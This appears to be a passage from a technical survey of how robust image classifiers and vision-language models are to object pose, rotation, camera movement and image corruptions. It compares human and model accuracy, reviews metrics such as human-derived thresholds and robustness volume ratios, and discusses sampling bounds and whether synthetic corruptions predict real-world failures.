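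In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested how well people recognize rotated objects. They rendered 51 objects in 180 random rotations each. For each object, they chose the upright view and a rotated view that the network Noisy Student had classified correctly. For the 45 objects that the network misclassified in at least one rotation, they also chose a misclassified view. Participants then picked between the correct label and a wrong one that the network had ranked highly, so guessing would score 50%.

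| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds per image, and rotation made no measurable difference to their performance. So the rotated pictures of objects like these contain enough information to choose the right label, and missing information can't explain most of the networks' errors. However, choosing between two labels is easier than naming an object unaided, because someone puzzled by a picture can check whether "stretcher" or "matchstick" fits it better.

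The classifiers' 67.1% isn't an average over random poses, because nearly half of the rotated views were chosen for having fooled a similar network. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the views that Noisy Student got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76%

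This is still far below people's performance, but nine points better than the published average. People did about equally well on both groups.

Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to human accuracy in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues caution that the 3D models were available online, so they may have been in Gemini's training data. On the views that Noisy Student had misclassified, rewording the prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

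Much of the newer work tests whether a model can describe or use a pose, which is harder than recognising an object regardless of its pose. In *RotBench* (2025), models had to identify how far a photograph had been rotated. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got every orientation right for only 5 of 50 photographs, and both failed at all three rotations (90, 180 and 270 degrees) for 4. For the other 41, success depended on the angle or the model.

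*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests detecting a rotation separately from estimating its size. Nine open models detected whether an object had turned with 84.2% accuracy, but scored 39.2% when choosing a rough angle, where chance is 33.3% and people score 88.9%. A model could fail the angle test and still have a low violation fraction, since recognising a chair doesn't require estimating how far it has turned.

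The way such tests divide up the angles can itself create failures. *Ultimate3D* (2026) shows models confusing "back left" with "left" when the true direction was within a few degrees of the boundary between the two labels. It also shows them reversing objects whose front and back look nearly alike. Over a continuous range of yaw angles, confusions between neighbouring labels would form narrow bands around each boundary, and these bands would cover more of the range as the number of labels grew.

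Scores in this area have risen quickly. On one 3D setting of *MultiView-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models combine several views of an arrangement, GPT-4o scored 2.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.3%. GPT-4o's 2024 score of 84.8% on rotated objects is therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

The difference between occasional and consistent success remains large in 3D language models, which answer questions about scanned rooms. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (2026) asked each question from several rotated viewpoints. The best model, GPT4Scene, scored 55.5% when it had to answer correctly for one rotation and 0.5% when it had to answer correctly for four.

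Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, look for the most harmful pose. They start from a single natural photograph and search for a 3D change to the object that makes vision-language models misdescribe it. They could reproduce these poses with physical objects, and the models still failed when the background changed. Like the internet photographs from 2018, this shows that harmful poses exist outside a renderer, but not what share of the range they make up.

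### Ranges set by what people can see

Researchers chose all the ranges described so far, often as round numbers. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, instead derive the range from an experiment with people. A network should cope with any change that doesn't affect human performance, however large.

A fixed range of parameter values can't express this. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, while the same shift can wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the effect on the picture. Their visual change, Δv, comes from two existing measures of image quality. VSNR detects whether a change is visible at all. VIF compares the information in the changed image with that in the original, giving 1 for no loss and more than 1 for an improvement. The definition is

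Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF otherwise

so Δv runs from 0 to 1. One of their altered car photographs has a Δv of 0.507 and a more heavily altered one has 0.985.

The researchers tested eight changes, including brightness, contrast, blur and artificial frost, with about 2,000 participants recruited online. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then said whether the picture contained a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and collected five answers per picture.

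Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on unaltered or barely altered pictures. This gives two thresholds for each change. Up to t_c, people's accuracy holds. Up to t_p, people keep giving the same answer as they gave for the original. The thresholds lead to two requirements for a network:

- Correctness-preservation: accuracy on altered images with Δv up to t_c must be at least as high as on the originals.
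- Prediction-preservation: the share of labels that stay the same for Δv up to t_p must be at least as high as for the mildest changes.

The second requirement needs no true labels, so engineers can check it on unlabelled images from the place where they will use the system. One minus the share of labels kept is the violation fraction averaged over images and over the settings within the human range for each image.

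| Change (ImageNet) | t_c | t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's worked example gives brightness thresholds of 0.8 and 0.86, which match neither the ImageNet values in this list nor the CIFAR-10 values of 0.78 and 0.89. The contrast thresholds are also puzzling, because people's answers become less stable at 0.28 but their accuracy holds until 0.77. With only two possible answers, each changed answer is either a new mistake or a correction. Accuracy could therefore hold only if corrections roughly offset new mistakes, so the gap may be due to noise in the estimates.

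These ranges differ from those of ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that applies each change at five preset strengths. Its brightness changes extend past the point where people can recognize the picture, so a network can fail on pictures that people can't recognize either. Its noise, blur and frost stop before that point, which leaves some pictures that people can recognize untested.

None of the 13 networks met either requirement with 95% confidence, but the gaps were often small. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 kept 99.37% of its labels within the human range for brightness, a mean violation fraction of 0.63%. On CIFAR-10, the fraction was 5.5% for an ordinarily trained network under brightness changes and 11.2% for the worst network under contrast changes. The ImageNet figures are low partly because the task is coarse. Confusing a minivan with a minibus, which counted as a failure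 in the 2018 pose study, doesn't matter when the question is only whether there is a car.

The statistical test was also too strict for networks this accurate. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the altered images, a gap of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. The network could pass only if its accuracy on the altered images exceeded its accuracy on the originals by 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.0 point, which would require an accuracy of 100.5%. The standard deviation describes how accuracy varies between batches of 50 images, so larger batches would reduce it but more batches wouldn't.

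Human thresholds set the limits of the range but not how much weight each part of it should get. Hu and colleagues sample the parameters uniformly and acknowledge that heavy snow, for instance, matters less in the tropics. The thresholds are also group averages, so the range still includes some pictures that most people get wrong.

Viewing time also affects the thresholds. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people recognised 69.8%, 88.4% or 98.9% of rotated objects depending on how long they could look. A pose range based on a glance would therefore be narrower than one based on two seconds of viewing. Hu and colleagues allow 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with networks fair, but a driver watching an obstacle approach usually has longer.

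Applying the method to pose would require a different measure of change, since VIF suits only changes that resemble local fading plus noise. One could skip Δv and measure recognition directly at each angle and distance, but Ollikka and colleagues explain why this is difficult with everyday objects. Once people have seen an object in one orientation, they recognise it more easily in others, so each person can judge each object only once. Using a different object for each orientation doesn't solve the problem, because the same rotation may hide the face of a watch but leave a chair easy to recognise. They suggest using artificial objects, which would give cleaner thresholds but wouldn't show how far a real bus can tip before people stop recognising it.

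## Volumes over viewing angles and the cost of more parameters

A million random poses can show how often a network fails over six pose parameters, but not where the failures lie or how far the camera can move from a good view. To answer such questions for two parameters, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) mapped network confidence in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They varied the camera's azimuth, its direction around the object, over the full circle, and its elevation from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead. They used 100 three-dimensional models, ten in each of ten classes such as chair, cup and bathtub, and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class every three degrees in both angles. This took about 4,000 images per object, or 1.6 million evaluations for four networks.

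Inception-v3 was very confident over wide areas of these maps, but some of those areas contained patches where its confidence dropped sharply. Hamdi and Ghanem call these patches "traps" and found them more often for complicated shapes such as chairs. In one example, a small change in viewing angle cut Inception-v3's confidence on a teapot from 100% to almost zero, although people in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle.

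To compare networks, they defined the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio (SRVR). An algorithm starts from one view and grows a box of views around it in which the network should stay confident. The score is

SRVR = average volume of the box / volume of the whole range

where the average covers several starting views and all the objects. With two parameters, the volume is an area in square degrees.

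| Network | SRVR | Top-1 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

The most accurate network on photographs, Inception-v3, has the lowest score. Its gap to AlexNet is less than one percentage point, so the order at the bottom could easily change with other objects. ResNet-50's lead is much larger, but the choice of objects favoured it. Hamdi and Ghanem accepted an object only if ResNet's average confidence over the whole range reached 0.1. This excluded objects that Inception-v3 recognised well but ResNet-50 did not.

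### Growing a box from one view

With azimuth alone, the box is an interval from a to b. Let f(u) be the network's confidence in the correct class at azimuth u. The simplest of the three growing methods looks for the interval that maximises

∫ f(u) du − (λ/2)(b − a)²

where the integral runs from a to b. The second term penalises width, because otherwise the interval would keep growing wherever confidence was above zero. The method works as follows:

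1. Start with a tiny interval around the chosen view.
2. Run the network at both ends.
3. Move b outwards by η(f(b) − λ(b − a)), and move a outwards by the same rule with f(a) in place of f(b). A negative result moves the end inwards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 800 rounds in the published experiments.

The step size η and λ were both 0.1. Confidence never exceeds 1, so even for a perfect network, growth has to stop at a width of 1/λ, which is only 10 degrees if the angles are in degrees. This helps explain why the simple method usually found the smallest regions.

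The second method drops the penalty and compares the interval with its surroundings. It runs the network at two extra points, A and B, which lie beyond a and b by 2.5% of the interval's width. The end b then moves outwards by

η(2f(b) − 1.025f(B) − 0.025f(A))

Suppose confidence is 1 from 60 to 120 degrees and 0 elsewhere, and the search starts at 90. At first, b advances by 0.095 degrees per round. When B passes 120, f(B) drops to zero and b speeds up to 0.2 degrees per round. When b also passes 120, all the terms are zero and b stops. After about 310 rounds, the method has found the correct interval to within 0.2 degrees.

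The third method also uses the slope of the confidence at each end, so it needs access to the network's internals.

### How a box can contain a trap

In one dimension, the ends of the interval pass over every angle it grows to include. The second method moves them at most 0.2 degrees per step, so a zero-confidence trap wider than that would stop it.

With n parameters, the box has 2^n corners, which is four for two parameters and 256 for eight. All three methods run the network at the corners, treat its average output there as the average over the box, and then move each side according to the values at the corners. The corners trace only a few paths through the range, so a trap between those paths has no effect.

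For example, suppose a network has full confidence everywhere except in a square region at azimuths from 100 to 110 degrees and elevations from 35 to 45, where its confidence is zero. A box that starts at azimuth 90 and elevation 40 grows as a square, so its corners move along two diagonals and never enter this region. When the box is 80 degrees wide, it contains the whole region, but every confidence measured at its corners has been 1. The region fills only 1.6% of the box, but the result would be the same if the network failed at every view off the two diagonals.

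Hamdi and Ghanem define a robust box as one in which confidence is high on average and varies little, but their algorithms never check either condition inside the box. Testing the network on random views from the finished box would check both with little computation. In the example, 200 random views would have a 96% chance of including at least one in the trap.

### What the ratio measures

Even with perfect boxes, the ratio isn't 1 minus the violation fraction. Suppose there is one parameter and the network succeeds on several separate stretches of the parameter's range. A random starting point lands in a stretch covering a share s of the range with probability s, and the box then has volume s. The expected score is therefore the sum of the squares of these shares.

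A single stretch covering 80% of the range gives a score of 64%, while four stretches of 20% each give 16%, even though the violation fraction is 20% in both cases. A score like ResNet-50's 16.79% could also come from a single stretch covering 41% of the range, with a violation fraction of 59%. The score is higher for unbroken regions, which makes it useful for judging how far a camera can drift from a good view, but it doesn't measure how often the network fails.

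The published scores are even harder to interpret because Hamdi and Ghanem used four fixed starting views and averaged the volumes from all three methods, which find different regions. The 16.79% is therefore not the size of any particular set of views. Hamdi and Ghanem warn that the score is not strict, since "the analyzer defines the semantic space of interest and the shapes used", and they trust comparisons between networks more. But selecting objects by ResNet's confidence affects those comparisons too.

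Measuring volume in degrees also gives extra weight to views from overhead, as uniform angles did in the six-parameter pose study. Elevations above 60 degrees make up 30% of the elevation range but only 11% of the viewing directions within it.

For two parameters, growing boxes also takes more network evaluations than drawing the map. The three methods together evaluate the network 16 times per round, or 51,200 times per object with four starting views and 800 rounds. The map needs about 4,000 evaluations. Recording the predicted label at each point of the map also gives a direct estimate of the violation fraction.

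### What grows with the number of parameters

The map loses its advantage as parameters are added. Hamdi and Ghanem used 180 points for their teapot plot, one for every 2 degrees of azimuth. A grid with 180 points for each of n parameters needs 180^n evaluations. At 1,000 images per second, two parameters would take about half a minute, three would take 1.6 hours and eight would take 35 million years.

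The table compares this amount of computation with the amount needed to grow one box for 800 rounds by the simplest method, and with the number of random draws needed to estimate the violation fraction to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

| Parameters | Grid | One box | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 1,600 | 18,445 |
| 2 | 32,400 | 3,200 | 18,445 |
| 3 | 5.8 million | 6,400 | 18,445 |
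| 8 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 204,800 | 18,445 |
| 63 | 10^142 | 7 × 10^21 | 18,445 |

The last column comes from a formula in *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking networks by sampling:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the allowed error and 1 − β is the confidence. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, which is known as the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. The bound covers the whole distribution of a score, so the same draws also show how often the correct class loses by more than a given margin, with the same error limit for every margin.

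Precise estimates take many samples, because halving the error quadruples the number of draws. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) calculate that a standard estimate to within 0.0005 at 99% confidence would take over 55 million draws, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics card for a large network. They use a looser bound than the formula in *SAVER*, which gives 10.6 million draws for the same error and confidence. That is still a lot for a single image.

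Random sampling remains practical as parameters are added because it estimates only how much of the range fails. Grids and corner checks are used to locate the failures, so they need more computation with each added parameter. The span of the largest failing block that a random sample can miss when it finds no failures also grows with each parameter.

### Nine parameters by sampling

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) varied nine parameters of a rendered scene: the camera's azimuth, elevation, distance and roll, the light's azimuth, elevation and power, and the background's hue and saturation. It used Latin hypercube sampling to choose the parameter values for 5,000 images per object. This method divides each parameter's range into 5,000 equal slices, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values of different parameters at random. The images cover each parameter's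 range evenly but leave most combinations of values untested.

They went back to a grid to map one strawberry in detail over background hue and camera azimuth. This took 100 × 100 = 10,000 images, twice as many as the sample over all nine parameters. A grid that fine over all nine would need 10^18 images.

They tested 20 image classifiers, including the AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 designs from the 2019 comparison, on objects from 100 classes. For each image, they recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier chose the wrong label. They then fitted a formula to predict the margin from the nine parameters. Camera distance had the largest effect on average, and the margin also fell sharply at very high and very low elevations. Light direction and strength had less effect.

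Such a breakdown can show that two networks fail equally often but in different scenes, which a single fraction can't show. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, for example, had nearly the same accuracy on both photographs and rendered scenes, but they responded differently to background saturation and light power. However, the fitted formulas describe only smooth trends, so they would miss a small region where a network fails.

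Galella and colleagues also chose their objects in a way that was less biased towards any one network. They used a search algorithm to look for a setting at which at least one of three networks with different designs recognised the object, and included only objects that had such a setting. Even so, none of the 20 networks recognised a scarf in any of the sampled images. The settings that work for a scarf probably make up less than about 0.06% of the range (3/5,000), so random sampling can miss settings that a directed search finds.

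### Searches and guarantees

Many methods for richer scenes search for failures without measuring how much of the range those failures fill. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes the camera with 10 numbers and each light with 11, for a total of 21 parameters with one light and 54 with four. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) uses up to 147 lighting coefficients. It also tests a model of natural skylight with only three parameters, where failures still exist but are harder to find. Extra parameters help an attacker, who needs only one failure, but make it impossible to map all the failures.

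ViewFool searches for a distribution of harmful camera positions instead of a single one. According to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), the method rewards spread-out distributions but still doesn't find a diverse set of harmful views.

Guaranteed bounds on the fraction are limited to far fewer parameters. The method of Mirman and colleagues follows a single parameter through a generative model. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers all six parameters of the camera's position and rotation, but it bounds the picture, not the network's answer. Its scenes consist of up to 750,000 coloured, partly transparent blobs. For a continuous range of camera movements, such as a 10-centimetre slide past a toy bulldozer, the program computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take.

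A verifier could check a network on these pixel ranges and bound the violation fraction cell by cell, as for the runway classifier. But cutting each of six parameters into only ten pieces would produce a million cells. The pixel ranges would also make the bounds loose, as with rotation.

### When the range has 63 dimensions

*PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) grew boxes of failures for networks that estimate a person's pose from a picture. The pose has 63 parameters, three angles for each of 21 joints. A network fails on a pose when its estimated joint positions are off by more than 90 millimetres on average.

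Checking the corners of one such box would take 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18, images per round. Liu and colleagues avoid this by working on one joint at a time. Starting from a pose that fails, their program samples poses just beyond the box's current limit for that joint. If all of them fail and the body position is physically possible, it moves the limit outwards. They then test 200 random poses from each finished box, the kind of check the 2019 method lacks. Only 0.4% to 1.3% of these poses did not fail.

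They report the length of the box's diagonal instead of its volume. The diagonal averages 3.9 radians for PARE, the most robust of the four networks, and 8.5 for HMR, the least robust. If all 63 sides were equal, each would be 28 degrees long for PARE and 62 degrees for HMR. HMR's box would then have about 10^21 times the volume of PARE's, although its sides would be only 2.2 times as long.

Volume would also make the failures look negligible. Even if each joint angle could vary by only 90 degrees, PARE's box would fill about 3 × 10^−32 of the range, and a random sample of any realistic size would miss it. Yet 241 of 320 searches found a failing region for PARE. Volume is therefore as misleading with 63 parameters as it is in pixel space, even though every parameter has a clear physical meaning.

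These regions matter in practice despite their tiny volume. Liu and colleagues found photographs of dancers in similar poses on which the networks made similar errors. They retrained PARE on poses from the failing boxes, which cut its average error on the dancers from 99 to 87 millimetres. Retraining on the same number of poses drawn at random from the whole range cut it only to 95.

However, a box's length can't replace a failure rate. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) applied the same growing method to text-to-image models and also measured how often random samples failed. GLIDE's failing regions were 2.5 times as large as those of Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.060 against 0.024), but GLIDE's random samples failed 19 times as often (50.5% against 2.7%).

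## Failures outside the chosen parameters

A violation fraction covers one family of changes and may give no information about others. A linear classifier can be completely unaffected by brightness changes and still fail under a faint pixel attack. To see whether trained networks can also resist one family and fail under another, Engstrom and colleagues ran their 775-point grid of rotations and shifts on networks trained to resist pixel attacks. The table gives accuracies, and its last two columns use only the grid's shifts or only its rotations.

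| Data and training | Clean | One random setting | Full grid | Shifts only | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% | 89.80% | 70.98% |
| MNIST, pixel attacks | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% | 34.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 66.17% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel attacks | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% | 59.02% | 20.98% |

On MNIST, the pixel-trained network does far worse on the full grid than the standard network, and shifts seem to be the reason. Rotations alone fool the two networks about equally often, but shifts alone cut the pixel-trained network's accuracy to 34.13%. Its accuracy under a single random shift is still 93.72%, so average accuracy reveals little of the problem.

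On CIFAR-10, pixel training helps slightly after accounting for the lower clean accuracy. Of the images it initially classifies correctly, the pixel-trained network classifies 7.5% correctly at every point in the grid, compared with 3.0% for the standard network. Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness largely orthogonal, meaning that gaining one does little for the other. That fits the CIFAR-10 results fairly well, but on MNIST the pixel-trained network does clearly worse than the standard one.

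Another experiment combined the attacks by searching for the most harmful pixel noise on top of rotations and shifts. Accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the separate losses. For example, if noise alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and rotations and shifts alone lower it by 30, the two together lower it by about 50. This doesn't prove that the attacks break different images, because a combined attack can also break an image that survives each change alone. A network could therefore pass both tests separately and still fail on an image that is both noisy and rotated.

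### Training on one kind of damage

A network trained on one kind of noise can fail on another that looks similar to people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, with each network trained on a single kind of distortion. The networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Training on uniform noise didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise either.

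Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Two more networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. Each reached high accuracy on the eight distortions it was trained on but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. Its improvement over chance on the missing noise was therefore at most an eighth of the specialised network's.

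Noise training can transfer much better than this. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a ResNet-50 on carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise. The network matched the previous best results on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of 15 preset corruptions. Only three of those are noise, and the others include blur, weather and compression. However, a network's average on the benchmark can rise while it stays weak on some corruptions.

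Results at one strength of a change may not even hold at another. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared networks at seven levels of contrast and found that their ranking could change with the level. Averaging over all the levels hides these changes.

### Digital changes and real photographs

All these corruptions are formulas applied to finished photographs. It is hard to tell whether robustness to them carries over to new photographs, because more accurate networks tend to do better on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for this in a comparison of 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. They defined the effective robustness of a network f as

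ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is the accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the accuracy expected on the new set from a standard network with the same acc₁. Suppose standard networks that score 80% on the ordinary set typically score 70% on the new photographs. A network that scores 80% and 73% then has an effective robustness of 3 points.

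One of the new test sets, ImageNetV2, was a reproduction of the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with robustness to digital corruptions (r = 0.24) and practically not at all with robustness to pixel attacks (r = −0.05). Training on much more data helped in several cases, but at best it only reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

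ImageNetV2 is an indirect test of robustness to rotation or noise, since its photographs needn't be more tilted or noisier than the originals. Video is a more direct test, and Taori and colleagues also scored each network on the worst frame within ten frames of a chosen one. Networks trained against pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But the training had lowered accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below ordinary ResNet-50s on those frames.

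Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the individual digital changes that better predicted results on new photographs, but training on either one did not produce substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

Later results are more favourable to digital tests. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on digitally altered photographs with scores on real ones taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average over 15 digital corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the real-world score, but individual corruptions varied widely:

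| Digital change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

With a correlation of 0.270, a network's brightness score accounts for only about 7% of the differences in performance between networks at night. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't reproduce the headlights, deep shadows and sensor noise found in night scenes. The high correlations should also be read with some caution, because Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores without the correction that Taori and colleagues use. A generally better network would score higher in both digital and real snow, even if it had no special robustness to either.

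In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a real camera to make the changes. In a dark room, they showed 2,000 photographs on a large screen and photographed the screen with the ceiling lights on and off. They varied the camera's shutter speed, aperture (the size of the lens opening) and ISO value (the sensor's sensitivity to light). They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways, always with cropping, resizing and flipping, and measured its accuracy on three test sets.

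| Added to the fine-tuning | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Basic digital changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic and advanced digital changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Camera images | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of these | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The advanced digital changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the camera images by 1.3 points. Fine-tuning on camera images raised camera accuracy by 6.2 points without lowering the other scores. But the training and test images came from the same screen in the same room, so some of that gain may be specific to the studio.

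The test images also form a grid over four physical parameters, with 27 manual camera settings under two lighting conditions. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 50.2% accuracy over this grid but only 32.2% with automatic exposure. The largest version of DINOv2 averaged 79.6% on the grid and 84.3% with automatic exposure. Weighting all the settings equally would therefore overstate ResNet-50's accuracy with automatic exposure and understate DINOv2's. Some settings in the grid were also so extreme that the photographs lost the details needed to recognise anything.

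Unlike most objects, a screen emits light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, to make the test more realistic. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it consists of photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Prints reflect the light in the room, as most objects do, but they are still flat.

Training on synthetic images can sometimes improve accuracy on real ones. *CNS-Bench* reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an even mix of synthetic images and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on a set of real photographs with similar changes. Accuracy on ImageNet itself didn't fall significantly.

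### Turning the picture, the object or the camera

Abbas and Deny compared three kinds of rotation using the same 3D objects. They turned the whole picture, turned the object like a clock hand in front of an upright background, and turned the object so that other sides came into view. The Noisy Student networks, whose training included random image rotations, were highly robust when the whole picture turned but less robust to either rotation of the object alone. A violation fraction near zero for image rotation therefore wouldn't show that a network can recognise a bus lying on its side on an upright road.

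Rolling a camera about its line of sight does turn the whole picture, so image rotation is a fair model of it apart from the corners and the interpolation. Turning the camera sideways isn't equivalent to shifting the picture, however. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, give the exact rule. If the camera turns by an angle ψ, the new pixel at column u takes its value from column u₀ of the old picture, where

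u₀ = f × (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

Both columns count from the centre of the picture, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels.

If a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels turns sideways by 5 degrees, the centre of a 300-pixel-wide picture moves by 26 pixels, but the two edges move by 31 and 34. Shifting the whole picture by 26 pixels would put the edges 5 to 8 pixels out of place. The turn also shrinks one edge vertically by about 5% and stretches the other by about 4%, so parallel lines in the picture start to converge. No combination of image rotation, shift and uniform scaling can do this, because all three keep parallel lines parallel.

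Moving the camera to a new position is harder to imitate, since near objects shift more than distant ones and uncover what was behind them. Durand and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the scene is mostly flat, like a traffic sign or a runway. Six numbers describing the camera's movement then determine every pixel value. Durand's team encloses each value between connected straight segments, as Batten and colleagues did for simpler transformations. Using these bounds, they found that some networks from the verification competition's benchmarks were systematically vulnerable to camera movement.

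A range defined in physical units can also look more varied than it is. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) tests networks that control a robot from camera images. The camera's three angles vary uniformly by up to 1 degree either way, and its position varies by up to 1 millimetre along each of three axes. If the focal length were 300 pixels and objects were a metre away, turning the camera sideways by 1 degree would shift the image by about 5 pixels, while moving it sideways by 1 millimetre would shift the image by only 0.3 pixels. The angles would then cause nearly all of the change, even though the range has six parameters.

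### Smooth distortions

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) attacked networks with distortions far more varied than rotations. Every pixel gets its own horizontal and vertical displacement, but neighbouring pixels still move together, like points on a stretched rubber sheet. A CIFAR-10 image needs 2,048 displacement values, two thirds as many values as pixel noise needs. A greyscale digit needs twice as many displacement values as it has pixels.

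A penalty keeps the distortion smooth. The attack looks for the displacements that minimise

L_adv + τ × L_flow

The first term falls as the network's scores move towards a wrong label that the attacker has picked. The second adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, and τ sets the weight given to smoothness. Shifting the whole picture adds nothing to the second term, because every pixel moves by the same amount, but pulling neighbours apart makes it large.

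The attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and on between 28% and 50% against networks trained to resist pixel attacks. Pixel training therefore gives partial protection against smooth distortions, but much less than it gives against pixel attacks. Those succeeded at most 9% of the time on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10.

People could hardly see the distortions. In 2,740 trials, participants saw an original and a distorted photograph side by side for two seconds and picked the one that looked more realistic. They picked the distorted one 47% of the time, and 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. If they guessed whenever they noticed nothing, they noticed the distortion in about 6% of trials.

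*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that this kind of attack mostly rearranges pixels within small regions, especially where colours change abruptly, rather than moving whole shapes. A network that resists it could therefore still fail under an ordinary rotation. The success rates also don't measure what share of smooth distortions cause failures, because the attack searches for a single harmful one. Measuring that share by volume would have the same faults as in pixel space, because each image has thousands of displacements.

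*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) limits the freedom in another way. An engineer supplies the original image and several altered versions, such as ones with motion blur or dust on the lens, and the verifier checks every blend of them. Ten altered versions give ten parameters, and the engineer knows what each one stands for. However, some blends, such as the grey X made from two rotated 1s, could not be real photographs.

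### The thin-set objection

Such failures to transfer support a general objection to measuring robustness with a few parameters. The rotated copies of an image form a curve in pixel space, and adding two shifts extends the curve only to a three-dimensional surface. A system in use will almost never receive an image that lies exactly on that surface. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that the possible distortions are unlimited, so nobody can train a network on all of them. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, which is why researchers rely on fixed benchmarks.

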